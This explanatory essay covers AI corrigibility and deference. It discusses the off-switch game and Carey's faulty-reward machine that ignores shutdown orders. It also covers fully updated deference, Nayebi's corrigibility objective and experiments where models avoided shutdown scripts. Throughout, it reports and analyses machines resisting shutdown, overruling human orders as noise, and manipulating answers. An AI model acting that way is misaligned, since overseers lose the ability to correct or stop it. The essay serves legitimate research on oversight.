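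In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can resolve them by commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her theory, when people's other reasons leave a choice open, they can strengthen the reasons for one option by an act of will, and in doing so make themselves the kind of people for whom that choice is rational.

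On this account, a person can settle a matter by committing to an answer. If the resident commits herself to an ordinary life, her commitment gives her more reason to live it. Her answer is not evidence that this life ranked higher, since there was no ranking. Information may still be valuable before she answers, because it could show that the two lives are not on a par after all.

A prediction cannot replace such an answer. Suppose the machine predicts with 95% confidence that she would choose an ordinary life. It may not need to ask her if its task is to estimate what her informed self would conclude. But if the options are on a par, her commitment does not exist until she makes it, even if the machine predicts it correctly.

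The theory is controversial because it is unclear how an act of will can create or strengthen a reason. Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious. In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's simpler account, people merely *pick*, as a shopper picks one of several identical cans of soup. Picking also settles the matter but gives the person no new reason for her choice. A coin toss would then work just as well, unless she has a right to decide on other grounds.

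Someone who answers a hard question at random, or who thinks she is only taking part in a survey, has not committed herself to anything. The resident's commitment also concerns her own life. It gives her neighbour no reason to refuse the treatment, so a whole society would need some procedure for deciding together.

### Models without a complete ranking

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* contains two models of a person who cannot rank the options. In one, she notices a difference in value only if it exceeds a threshold σ. If the difference is smaller and the machine waits for her decision, she accepts both options. Benavoli and his co-authors then represent the payoff as a set of two numbers, the value of acting and the value of not acting, and subtract a penalty ε from each because she was imprecise.

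Suppose that not acting is worth 0, σ is 3 and ε is 0.5. The machine assigns probability 0.1 to the treatment being worth +10, 0.8 to +2 and 0.1 to −10, so acting has an expected value of 1.6. If the machine waits, she approves the treatment in the +10 case, which contributes 1, and refuses it in the −10 case, which contributes 0. In the +2 case she cannot tell the options apart, which contributes either 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 or 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The set of possible expected values for waiting is therefore {2.2, 0.6}.

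Since 1.6 lies between the two numbers, the machine needs a rule for comparing a number with a set. Benavoli and his co-authors consider two. A cautious rule lets the machine wait only if the lower number is at least as good as the alternatives, so here it would act. A permissive rule lets it wait if the higher number is at least as good, so here it would wait. What the person has said doesn't determine which rule is right, so the designer has to choose.

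The treatment in this model still has a definite value, but the person fails to notice it. If the machine knew that the treatment was worth +2, waiting would be worth {1.5, −0.5} and acting would be better by either rule. The model therefore represents a person who cannot see small differences, rather than one whose options are on a par.

In the other model, the person has several competing utilities. Suppose the treatment scores +5 for what people could achieve in a lifetime and −4 for relations between generations, and not acting scores 0 on both. Each option is better on one score and worse on the other, so neither *dominates*. The earlier results about deference carry over when one option dominates. Otherwise, the machine is undecided. Benavoli and his co-authors expect machines to defer more often in this model, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they do not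 prove it.

Dominance is also a poor test for hard choices. A treatment that scored +1,000 for achievement and −0.01 for relations between generations would also fail to dominate, although few people would hesitate to choose it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents which optimise several objectives cannot identify incommensurability, where values have no common measure. In this example, the machine could not decide on either treatment, and would need more information to identify that only one of them is a hard choice.

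### When there may be no utility function to learn

Spizzirri objects to assistance games in general because the machine in such a game is uncertain which utility function a person has, but cannot represent the possibility that she has none. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that critics have long questioned the assumptions behind preference-based alignment, and that most work in the field does not yet account for their criticism.

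Spizzirri's argument that no complete utility function exists relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. That view is not enough by itself, because a person with no common measure for liberty and equality may still be able to rank every pair of laws that a parliament might pass. A utility function requires a complete and consistent ranking of the options, so the argument succeeds only if some options are incomparable or on a par.

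Where such options exist, a Boltzmann learner will treat the resident's evenly split answers as indifference and choose based on any small advantage, such as a slightly lower cost. That is correct if she is indifferent, but not if the options are on a par. The mistake does little harm in everyday choices with a clear ranking and is most serious for decisions as large as this one.

Spizzirri argues that adding more objectives is not enough, because the machine must eventually choose one action. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time. Spizzirri rejects asking because it does not scale, and because a record of what people choose cannot establish what ought to happen. Chang's theory can answer the second criticism, because it does not treat a commitment as evidence of a ranking that already exists. But if a machine faced thousands of hard choices a day, people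 could not make a considered commitment on each one.

Spizzirri proposes a system whose values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, keep developing through interaction. Retraining on new answers would not be enough, because the system would pursue a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a system. Its values might also develop in a direction that people reject.

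### Governing how preferences form

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose regulating a system's influence on people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. They model a person's preferences and beliefs as parts of the situation that change over time, as Carroll and colleagues do with preferences. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only by methods that satisfy five constraints.

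| Constraint | What it requires | What a designer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values | How to measure the conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when she looks back at the end of a chosen period | When the period ends |
| Bounded influence | Preferences close to those she would have had under a baseline policy | The baseline and the permitted distance |
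| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that shape her preferences | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More protection for her future options when her preferences are unclear | Which options to protect |

The constraints address several problems that preference learning ignores. A system that converted Bob to conspiracy theories might satisfy reflective endorsement, because he would approve afterwards, but it would violate epistemic integrity and probably bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch without experiments and acknowledge that the choices in the right-hand column involve value judgements. The framework still requires some fitting, because the system has to estimate her well-being from what she says and does.

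The formula for bounded influence has a more specific problem. It measures the distance between her expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline, then limits both the distance at each step and the sum over all steps:

Σ_t distance(t) ≤ B, and distance(t) ≤ δ for every t.

δ limits how far preferences can ever move from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit how fast preferences change. If δ is 1 and a person's preferences move away by 0.1 at each step, they reach the limit after ten steps, and a slower pace would not let them go further. With a limit of 50 on the deviation summed over all steps, a lasting shift of 0.5 would also reach the limit after a hundred steps. The rule could therefore forbid gradual changes that the person welcomes, unless the baseline already includes them. Nobody knows how preferences would develop over a thousand-year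 life under any baseline.

Empowerment under uncertainty is better suited to futures without precedent, because it does not require judging whether they are good. It favours trials, reversible steps and more time to think. But delay also closes off options. If the region waits fifty years before deciding on the treatment, many residents will die of old age first, so a designer has to weigh the options they lose against the options that waiting preserves for others.

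## Why a machine that learns from answers may stop following them

A machine that serves the same person for years will receive thousands of answers from her. Each answer can improve its estimate of her values, and in the off-switch game, a machine that is more certain of those values has less reason to wait for her decision. The machine may therefore follow her less and less, even if nobody changes its design.

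### Obedience that declines with learning

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a repeated assistance game. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot then chooses which action to take. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and the robot has to infer the weights, θ, from the person's orders.

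One kind of robot follows every order, while another uses each order to improve its estimate of θ. Milli and colleagues define *obedience* as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would by following every order.

They prove that the best possible robot consults the person, and that its autonomy advantage is never negative. It obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, each order rules out any values θ under which another action would be better, so the ordered action is best under all that remain. If she sometimes errs, a robot that has seen enough orders knows θ and can recognise her mistakes.

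Suppose that two actions are always 2 units apart in value and that the person giving orders follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. She orders the worse action 27% of the time. At first the robot cannot tell which orders these are. Once it knows θ, it disobeys only those orders, so its obedience settles at 73% and it gains about 0.54 units per round over always obeying.

Milli and colleagues' simulations used 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, and the robot acted on the θ that made the person's orders most likely. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. With a less rational person, the robot learned more slowly because her orders were noisier evidence, but it eventually gained more by disobeying.

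In these simulations, the person has definite values, the robot's model of her is correct, and the robot ignores only orders she would take back if she saw her mistake.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) finds a similar trade-off for a machine that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a person for instructions. On average across many simple games, the more certain the machine is about which game it is playing, the more rational the person must be for asking her to be worthwhile. The paper raises but does not answer the question of whether continued learning could end the conditions under which machines ask.

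### Orders that no values can explain

Milli and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong list of features. A robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and still did better than one that followed every order.

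Suppose a machine describes clinic plans by only one feature, their cost, and three plans cost £1 million, £2 million and £3 million. The first plan is best if the resident prefers low costs and the third is best if she prefers high spending, so no weight on cost makes the second plan the single best choice. If she orders the second plan because the clinic would be near the bus station, the machine can only treat her order as a mistake. If the machine also recorded each clinic's distance from the bus station, it would have a possible explanation for her order and would be more likely to follow it. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

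Unexplained orders can also serve as a test of the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders even if its model recommends something else. For each order, it infers values from that order alone and checks whether those values recommend the ordered action. If the model includes the right features, they nearly always should. If too many orders fail the check, the robot treats its model as incomplete and obeys from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

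The test is useful because it treats apparent mistakes as evidence against the machine's model instead of against the person. But it detects only orders that no values in the model can explain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that it misses. (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game.) A person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the robot's software represents both as a single action, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly. After the test, the robot acts on its own judgement, and whenever it chooses this action, it carries out the worse of the two. If the better action was to shut down, the robot would ignore every later shutdown order.

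### A shutdown order that carries no information

Carey's main example is a machine with a sign error in its reward formula. The person's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe action worth 1, or start a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. After it starts the risky action, the person can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. In one case in ten, the machine's formula for the risky action is mistakenly 2 + 52θ.

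| Formula | Continue if θ = 0 | Continue if θ = 1 | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | −50 | 0 |
| With the sign error | 2 | 54 | 0 |

Suppose θ is 1. She orders the safe action, but the faulty machine starts the risky one, because by its formula the risky action is better for every value of θ. She then orders the machine to shut down.

With the correct formula, shutting down is best only if θ is 1, so this order would make the machine almost certain that θ is 1, and it would stop. With the faulty formula, continuing is best whether θ is 0 or 1. The machine assumes that she orders the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so it attributes her shutdown order to chance. A chance order is equally likely either way, so the machine's beliefs do not change and it continues, even though she gave the order deliberately and was right.

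The faulty formula and θ = 1 coincide 5% of the time, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can earn at most 2 each, which adds 1.9 at most. So whatever orders she gives, using the machine loses value on average. (Forcing it to obey shutdown orders would raise the average to 0.9, though designs that obey regardless have difficulties of their own.)

Carey chose these numbers to make the point, so they are not evidence of how common such errors are. They show that uncertainty about values does not protect anyone if every possibility the machine considers is wrong in the same way. The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the machine starts with correct beliefs and updates them correctly. Carey objects that people want an off switch mainly for when some other part of the system has failed.

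### Fully updated deference

In Carey's example, the shutdown order fails because of a programming error. Other critics argue that learning alone can make such an order fail. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a machine that gives equal probability to three sets of values. It starts to serve the first set and sees its programmers reaching for the off switch. It concludes that the first set is wrong and gives the other two a probability of 50% each.

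Suppose that serving the right set of values is worth 10 and serving the wrong set is worth 0, so picking one of the two is worth 5 on average. A compromise between them is also worth 5. If the machine shuts down, people will pursue their actual values less efficiently, which is worth 7. Shutting down looks best, as the supporters of uncertainty had hoped.

But the machine can also avoid being shut down, find out which set is right by observing people, and then serve it. That is worth 10 minus the value lost while learning, so the machine prefers it to shutting down if that loss is less than 3. In that case, the machine resists shutdown even before it has learned anything, because it expects to learn later.

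Once the machine has learned all it expects to learn, it has no informational reason to defer. If it predicted that people would object to its plans, it learns nothing new when they do. If it did not predict an objection, it may use its model of human error to explain the objection as a mistake.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it cannot learn people's values by observing them. According to Arbital, this would also remove the machine's reason for shutting down, which was that people's behaviour reflects their true values. If no observation could settle which values are right, the machine would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue that average like a fixed objective.

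*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem by describing a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is certain that it should make paperclips and uncertain only about the colour. When people ask it to shut down because it might get the colour wrong, it asks them what the colour is, they tell it red, and it makes red paperclips.

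The post also reports an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky points out that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. If the machine defers to people only to get information, its deference can end first on the questions that everyone, including the machine, knows least about. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to thousand-year lives being good, and acting is worth +10 if they are and −10 if they are not. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and because the machine knows that the resident is only guessing, nothing she could say would change that. It has no informational reason to wait for her, despite a 40% chance of doing harm. It may still ask her whether she wants a night ambulance, because she knows the answer to that.

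### Whether the loss of deference would matter

One reply to the critics is that a machine which has learned the right values does no harm by acting on them. In the example with three sets of values, the machine would achieve 10 by people's own standards, and shutting it down would leave them with 7. By resisting, it would prevent a mistake that they would regret if they understood the situation. On this view, people need a machine to defer only while it might be wrong about what they value.

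Russell replies that the real fault in examples such as the paperclips is the machine's prior. A machine could be certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. A properly designed machine would start with a weak prior over many possible values and narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. He adds that people might also object to the machine's continued observation, for instance if it uses scarce resources, so unless the machine was sure that observing was harmless, it would tell them what it intended to do and give them a chance to switch it off.

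Russell also argues that the prior need not be perfect. It could exclude people's exact values but include others so similar that serving them would give people 99.9% of the value they could have had, which would probably still be far better than they could do unaided. This is a strong reply if "similar" means that people get similar results. Similar descriptions of values would not be enough, because Skalse and Abate found that two reward functions with almost the same parameters can rank all policies in opposite orders.

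Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write would settle on values far from the true ones. Alexander thinks the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a model of human values that is wrong and beyond correction. The earlier example, in which 1,000 biased answers made a machine almost certain of the wrong preference, suggests that it could. That machine's error model left out a common kind of bias, but its assumptions about what people want were not absurd. One example does not support Yudkowsky's claim about every known rule, though, and he gives no proof of it in the exchange.

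Paul Christiano accepts a limited form of the critics' argument. Many researchers want people to be able to correct machines in case value learning fails. Christiano argues that uncertainty about values cannot provide this safeguard, because a machine that learns in the wrong way will eventually use its wrong conclusions to judge the corrections. In his view, designers therefore still have to get value learning right. He allows that someone could be optimistic if machines remain far from having learned everything they can.

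Some defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the critics are asking for the impossible, because nobody can learn from evidence and remain as easy to persuade as they were at the start. If people kept reversing their instructions without giving reasons, a good Bayesian machine would eventually conclude that they were confused, and it might be right. But if it observes something to which its model gives a one-in-a-billion chance, such as the sun failing to rise, it should suspect that the model is missing a possibility and look for one.

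This would help in Carey's example. The faulty machine assigns each shutdown order a probability below 1%, so ten independent orders should have a probability below one in 10²⁰. A machine that reserved even a tiny probability for explanations it had not considered would become less confident in its formula after receiving them. Carey's machine reserves none. Designers could change that, but Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable, so they would have to use approximations, which may also contain errors.

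Critics want a machine that can doubt its formula for learning from people as well as its current estimate, so that people can correct it even if that formula is wrong. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes this aim as something like humility. It is hard to achieve because an ordinary Bayesian machine treats its updated beliefs as the best guide available, whatever evidence it has just received.

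*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a reason the machine may still defer after it has settled its view of people's values. It may know what the resident wants but doubt its ability to achieve it, and her objection might then reveal a mistake in the plan. Clark argues that oversight becomes purely a hindrance only if the machine treats both its goal and its own competence as settled. The machine could then reduce that hindrance without harming anyone, for example by making people less likely to use their veto. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled goals are in AI systems, and that nobody has tested whether systems treat their own competence as settled.

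### The same refusal as correction and as noise

Suppose several machines are each 95% sure that the maternity merger would be good by the resident's own values, which is odds of 19 to 1. She studies the plan and says no. If a machine assumes that she is right with probability *q* on this question, then after her refusal

odds that the merger is good = 19 × (1 − q)/q.

| Accuracy the machine assumes | Probability that the merger is good after her "no" | What it does if the stakes are equal |
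|---|---|---|
| 98% | 28% | Drops the plan |
| 90% | 68% | Goes ahead |
| 60% | 93% | Goes ahead |

All three machines have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet only the first takes her refusal as a correction, and the last treats it as little more than noise. She would have to refuse eight times to stop the last machine, and the errors in her answers would have to be independent of one another. If the machine believed that all her refusals came from a dislike of change, a hundred of them would give it no more evidence than one.

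A machine may also revise its estimate of her accuracy because she disagrees with it. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 95% of the time, or someone who is guessing. If it is 60% sure of a plan and she refuses, its confidence in the plan drops to 36%, and its probability that she is a good judge falls only slightly, from 50% to 45%. If it is 99% sure of the plan, it remains 97% sure after she refuses, but its probability that she is a good judge falls to 11%.

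Now suppose she refuses a second, unrelated plan that the machine also gives a 99% probability of being good. That probability hardly changes, but the probability it assigns to her being a good judge falls to about 1%. This happens even if both plans were bad and she was right to refuse them.

### What an observer can check

When a machine overrules the resident, its confidence does not show that it was justified, since Carey's faulty machine is just as confident as a sound one. Its ability to predict her objections does not show this either, because a wrong account of her values can predict them equally well. A long record of obedience may only mean that she and the machine used to agree. If she later approves of the decision, that may be because the machine has influenced her.

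The observer can learn more from objections about facts. If a machine reports 93% confidence whenever it overrules such an objection, the people objecting should be right in about 7 of every 100 cases. If they were right in 30, the machine gives their objections too little weight. The observer could also give the machine plans with known flaws, have someone object to each flaw, and see whether it changes its decision. This works only if the machine treats the test plans like real ones.

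Other checks concern how the machine reached its decision. Before the resident answers, the observer could ask which answer would change the machine's plan. If none would, the consultation is only for show. The observer could also check what the machine's estimate of her accuracy is based on. Earlier answers that someone verified are better evidence than her disagreement with this plan. The test for unexplained orders would add a warning if her choices often made no sense under any values in the machine's model.

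These checks help much less when the dispute is purely about values. Suppose the machine and the resident agree on what the merger's effects would be, but the machine predicts that she would approve on reflection, and she refuses. Counting deaths or hours later will not show which of them was right about her values. The observer may know her well and be convinced that she means what she says, but that is one more human judgement. If the machine assumes that the resident and the observer are each right 60% of the time, independently, it would treat the observer's support for her as a second "no", and its confidence in the merger would fall only from 93% to 89%.

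## Grounds for deferring that do not depend on informative answers

Suppose the machine is right that the resident has no settled view on how much travel is worth a life, and that her answer depends on what she happened to read that morning. Her refusal of the merger is then almost no evidence about whether the merger would be good, but the machine still has to decide what to do.

The machine could act on its own estimate, obey her anyway, do nothing irreversible, or postpone the question until people can judge it better. In this example, the familiar action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and she approves it half the time regardless of its value. Postponing reduces the value by 1 and ends with a reliable judgement. The last column covers an overconfident machine, for which the true probability of a good result is only 0.4.

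| Policy | Value if the machine's 0.7 is right | Value if the truth is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on its own estimate | 4 | −2 |
| Obey her anyway | 2 | −1 |
| Do nothing irreversible (here, keep the three units) | 0 | 0 |
| Postpone, then follow a reliable judgement | 6 | 3 |

Obeying her is never the best policy in the table. Her answer is unrelated to the plan's value, so obeying it amounts to choosing at random between acting and not acting, and no other numbers would make that the single best policy. At best, obeying her limits the damage when the machine's own estimate is wrong, and it gives up good plans just as often. Any stronger case for obeying her has to rest on something other than the plan's expected value.

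A machine with a good record can reasonably act on its own estimate when little is at stake, such as when it chooses the order in which to back up files. But then nobody catches its mistakes. The same faulty model may also produce both its confidence in the plan and its belief that a person's answer would be uninformative.

A policy of doing nothing irreversible suits the decision about the treatment that stops ageing, because the effects of wrongly approving it could last for centuries. It is less clear what the policy requires for the maternity units. Keeping them open leads to two deaths a year, which are also irreversible, so someone has to decide whether those deaths count as the machine's doing.

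Postponing works best when people's judgement is about to improve. If a neighbouring region has just merged its own units, residents will soon be able to ask families there about the journeys. In the example, waiting for a reliable judgement is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 3. If that judgement never comes, the region bears the loss and gains nothing, and more time does not always give people a settled preference. Somebody also has to decide when people have become good enough judges, and a machine with that power could keep postponing until they agreed with it.

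### Authority that depends on better decisions

Philosophers have long asked why anyone should obey a person who may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a theoretical authority, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. A machine that consults a person about her values treats her as a theoretical authority on them, while a machine bound to defer to her treats her as a practical authority.

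Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, defends an influential account of practical authority called the service conception. Its central condition, the normal justification thesis, is that an agent must conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by letting the authority's command guide her than she otherwise would. A legitimate command then replaces some of her own reasons instead of being weighed against them. For example, a manager's instruction may exclude an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous.

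If the machine takes the employee's place and its reason for acting is the person's true objective, then under the thesis it should obey her if obeying serves that objective better than its own judgement would. By this same comparison, she had to be right more than 70% of the time, so the justification normally lapses when her answers give no information about the objective.

The need to coordinate can be a reason to defer even when answers are uninformative. A speed limit helps drivers mainly because they all follow the same one, and ambulance crews and midwives may likewise need a single plan more than they need the best plan. But a coin toss that everyone accepted would coordinate them just as well, so the need to coordinate does not explain why the resident should decide.

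The thesis could also give a machine authority over her. If the machine judged her good better than she did, she would conform better to her own reasons by obeying it. Raz limits this with an independence condition, under which authority is legitimate only on matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. His account therefore leaves some decisions to people however badly they make them, though reasonable people will disagree about which ones. *The Role of Authority* objects that being able to play a useful role is not enough to establish authority. A retired obstetrician may judge the merger better than the health board does without having any authority over it.

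### Who decides that an answer is uninformative

Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, examines the further condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A machine that follows Raz's account must therefore be able to tell whether the person's answers are any good. If it underrates her answers, it will stop obeying her even though they would have helped.

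If a machine decides for itself which of a person's answers are guesses, it can disregard any answer by lowering its estimate of her reliability. As the last section showed, two refusals may be enough to lower it that far. The person could instead say when she is guessing, but people do not always know when they are.

An outsider could decide instead, but would then have a power that others have abused. Southern states in the US once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. English law on mental capacity guards against a similar abuse by not treating an unwise decision as proof, by itself, that someone is unable to decide. Designers could apply the same rule to machines by fixing in advance which decisions belong to residents and not letting the machine count disagreement with its plan as evidence of incompetence. The machine would then have to accept some refusals that it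 correctly classifies as worthless.

### A right to decide badly

Consent theory supports deferring to a refusal even when the refusal is not evidence of anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A. John Simmons and Leslie Green hold that everyone has a right not to have others impose duties on them, and that only consent can waive this right. On this view, a refusal matters because it withholds consent. If a surgeon proposes an operation and the patient says no for a silly reason, the surgeon still has no permission to operate.

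A right to decide protects an uninformed refusal better than an uninformed approval, because a patient who agrees to a drug without knowing that it can kill her has not clearly consented to that risk. The machine therefore still has a duty to inform her, even though the decision is hers.

The right also has limits. John Locke held that consent cannot give a government the power "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. The resident's consent settles what a surgeon may do to her, but not what happens to 3,000 other families. If the merger needed everyone's consent, any one of them could block it. According to the encyclopedia, consent theory faces this difficulty with states too, because few people ever consent to be governed, so on a strict reading there may be no legitimate states.

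A machine might try to avoid the problem by announcing that the merger will go ahead unless people object. Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to object, and objecting is neither difficult nor very harmful to them. Lea Brilmayer adds that the proposer must have the standing to ask. If a window washer interrupts a board meeting to make a proposal, the board does not accept it by staying silent.

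Democratic accounts replace unanimous consent with a fair procedure. For philosophers such as Thomas Christiano, legitimate rule involves rulers and subjects recognising each other as free and equal. Someone who overrides a vote because he thinks it mistaken treats his own judgement as worth more than everyone else's, which is objectionable even if he is right. On this view, the machine should follow a vote against the merger even though half the voters were guessing. It need not follow the resident alone, since she has no right to decide for the region. These accounts also offer less to people who cannot vote, such as those who will be born into the society the voters choose.

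### Ranking deference above the task

A designer who accepts one of these grounds still has to build a machine that acts on it. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not interfere with their decision. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes making deference part of the machine's objective, so that deference does not have to follow from uncertainty about values. The machine maximises a weighted sum of five terms. The example weights in the table satisfy Nayebi's conditions when a task's value is between −10 and 10 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1.

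| Term | What it rewards | Possible scores | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the person's decision | −1 or +1 | 43 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as usable as before | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | −1 or +1 | 22 |
| Low impact | Leaving other goals as achievable as before | −1 or 0 | 21 |
| Task | The ordinary value of the outcome | −10 to +10 | 1 |

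A machine that waits instead of acting alone gains 2 × 43 = 86 from the deference term. It can lose at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 on truthfulness, impact and the task combined, and waiting never disables the switch, so waiting is always better. Nayebi's first theorem generalises this. If the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible, and only then pursues the task.

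The result holds regardless of what the person and the machine can each observe, so it rules out the cases in which Garber and colleagues found that better information reduced deference. It also holds however often the person makes mistakes. A machine that has learned everything it can about the person's values still defers, because the deference term does not depend on the machine's information.

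This is nearly true by construction, since the machine waits because waiting earns the most. The theorem shows that the five terms fit together and makes the conditions explicit. One is that the value of a task has a limit, because otherwise a valuable enough task would outweigh deference. Another is that her decision takes effect once the machine waits. The rules of the game guarantee this, but a real machine would need some other guarantee.

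The main difficulty is turning the terms into something a machine can compute. For current language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by how likely the model is to produce a signal to stop, which captures little of what it means to leave a decision to someone. A second theorem covers terms the machine has learned imperfectly. With the example weights, a combined error of 0.03 would limit the chance of an unauthorised act, a lie or an avoidable impact to 7%. But the learned score has to be that accurate in every possible situation, on a scale where deference alone is worth 43, and ordinary training reduces errors only on average, mostly in situations like those in the training data.

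The guarantees are weaker over many rounds. Nayebi's proof works without further measures only if the machine gives each round less than about a third of the weight of the previous round, which means it hardly plans ahead. For machines that plan further ahead, he relies on capping the rewards.

### Responsive and harmful

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. In his first example, acting is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the person approves everything. A fully corrigible machine waits, tells the truth, receives her approval and acts, which does more harm than stopping. The design does not let it decline, because switching itself off without a request is as much a failure of deference as acting without permission. In his second example, a machine disables its off switch and does something slightly beneficial, so people gain although they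 have no control over it.

Nayebi uses three conditions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) to show when a person's control over a machine benefits her. *Obedience* means that the machine shuts down whenever she asks. *Vigilance* means that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, continuing would be worth less on average than stopping. *Caution* means that stopping does no harm on average, so the machine cannot avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If all three hold, her expected result is at least zero.

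Vigilance rules out only mistaken approvals, so it does not require informative answers. As Carey and Everitt point out, someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant. Her refusals give no information about any particular plan, and a machine that obeys them does neither harm nor good. Evaluators who approve polished but faulty work are not vigilant, and the condition has no clear meaning for someone with no preference about the outcome.

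Carey and Everitt also give a reason for obedience based on the possibility that a person's values will change. They compare obedience with *shutdown alignment*, which means stopping whenever stopping would be better for the person, whether or not she asks. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user's request and then does the opposite of what the user says, which is what the user really wants, so it stops at the right times. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would do worse than no chatbot at all, so shutdown alignment without obedience does not guarantee protection when values change. They prove that as long as the overseer remains vigilant, an obedient machine never leaves her worse off than shutdown would, however her values change.

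A serious obstacle is that vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true values, which designers do not know how to write down. Debate, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and penalties for large impacts may come close, but the guarantee requires vigilance to be certain.

### Which requests call for compliance

A machine should not stop for everyone who tells it to, so Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines the problem relative to circumstances. Designers want a machine that, in certain circumstances, shuts down on request and does not try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those where continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad argues that existing work has not shown that such a machine is hard to build.

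Thorstad gives two reasons why a machine might comply. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, which is the informational argument again. A machine may also care about respecting the request itself. Thorstad's dog, for example, likes to eat disgusting things but prefers to drop them when asked. This second reason applies even if the machine is sure it can learn nothing from the request.

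Thorstad describes an experiment that suggests instructions alone can greatly reduce how often AI models avoid shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would run a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. After an instruction to allow it, the figure fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by other researchers, three leading models complied every time once the instructions explained how to shut down. Nothing important depended on the task, so the results are weak evidence of how a machine would act if it thought that complying with a request would lead to deaths.

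A rule tied to catastrophe is also hard for the machine to apply. If it wrongly believes its plan is safe, it will also believe the rule does not apply. Designers would need a category it can recognise without judging the plan's safety, such as any stop request from an authorised person. The machine would then also obey many mistaken requests.

Thorstad warns against sacrificing too much for compliance. One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer periods of operation, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In a small grid game, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a longer one, however many more coins the longer one offers. Nayebi's ranking has a similar drawback, because no benefit is large enough to justify acting without approval.

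### When someone else shapes the answer

If a person's answer about a plan does not depend on the plan's merits, it depends on something else, possibly chance, which then determines the outcome when a machine obeys her. Under consent theory, this can be acceptable when the matter is her own, since a patient who chooses her treatment by tossing a coin has still made the decision.

Another person, or the machine, may also determine the answer. A company that chooses the wording because it produces a yes has in effect made the decision, and has respected neither the values of the person it asks nor her right to decide. Protection against influence therefore matters at least as much for arguments from rights as for the informational argument. A consulting machine can discount an answer known to have been steered, whereas an obedient one carries it out.

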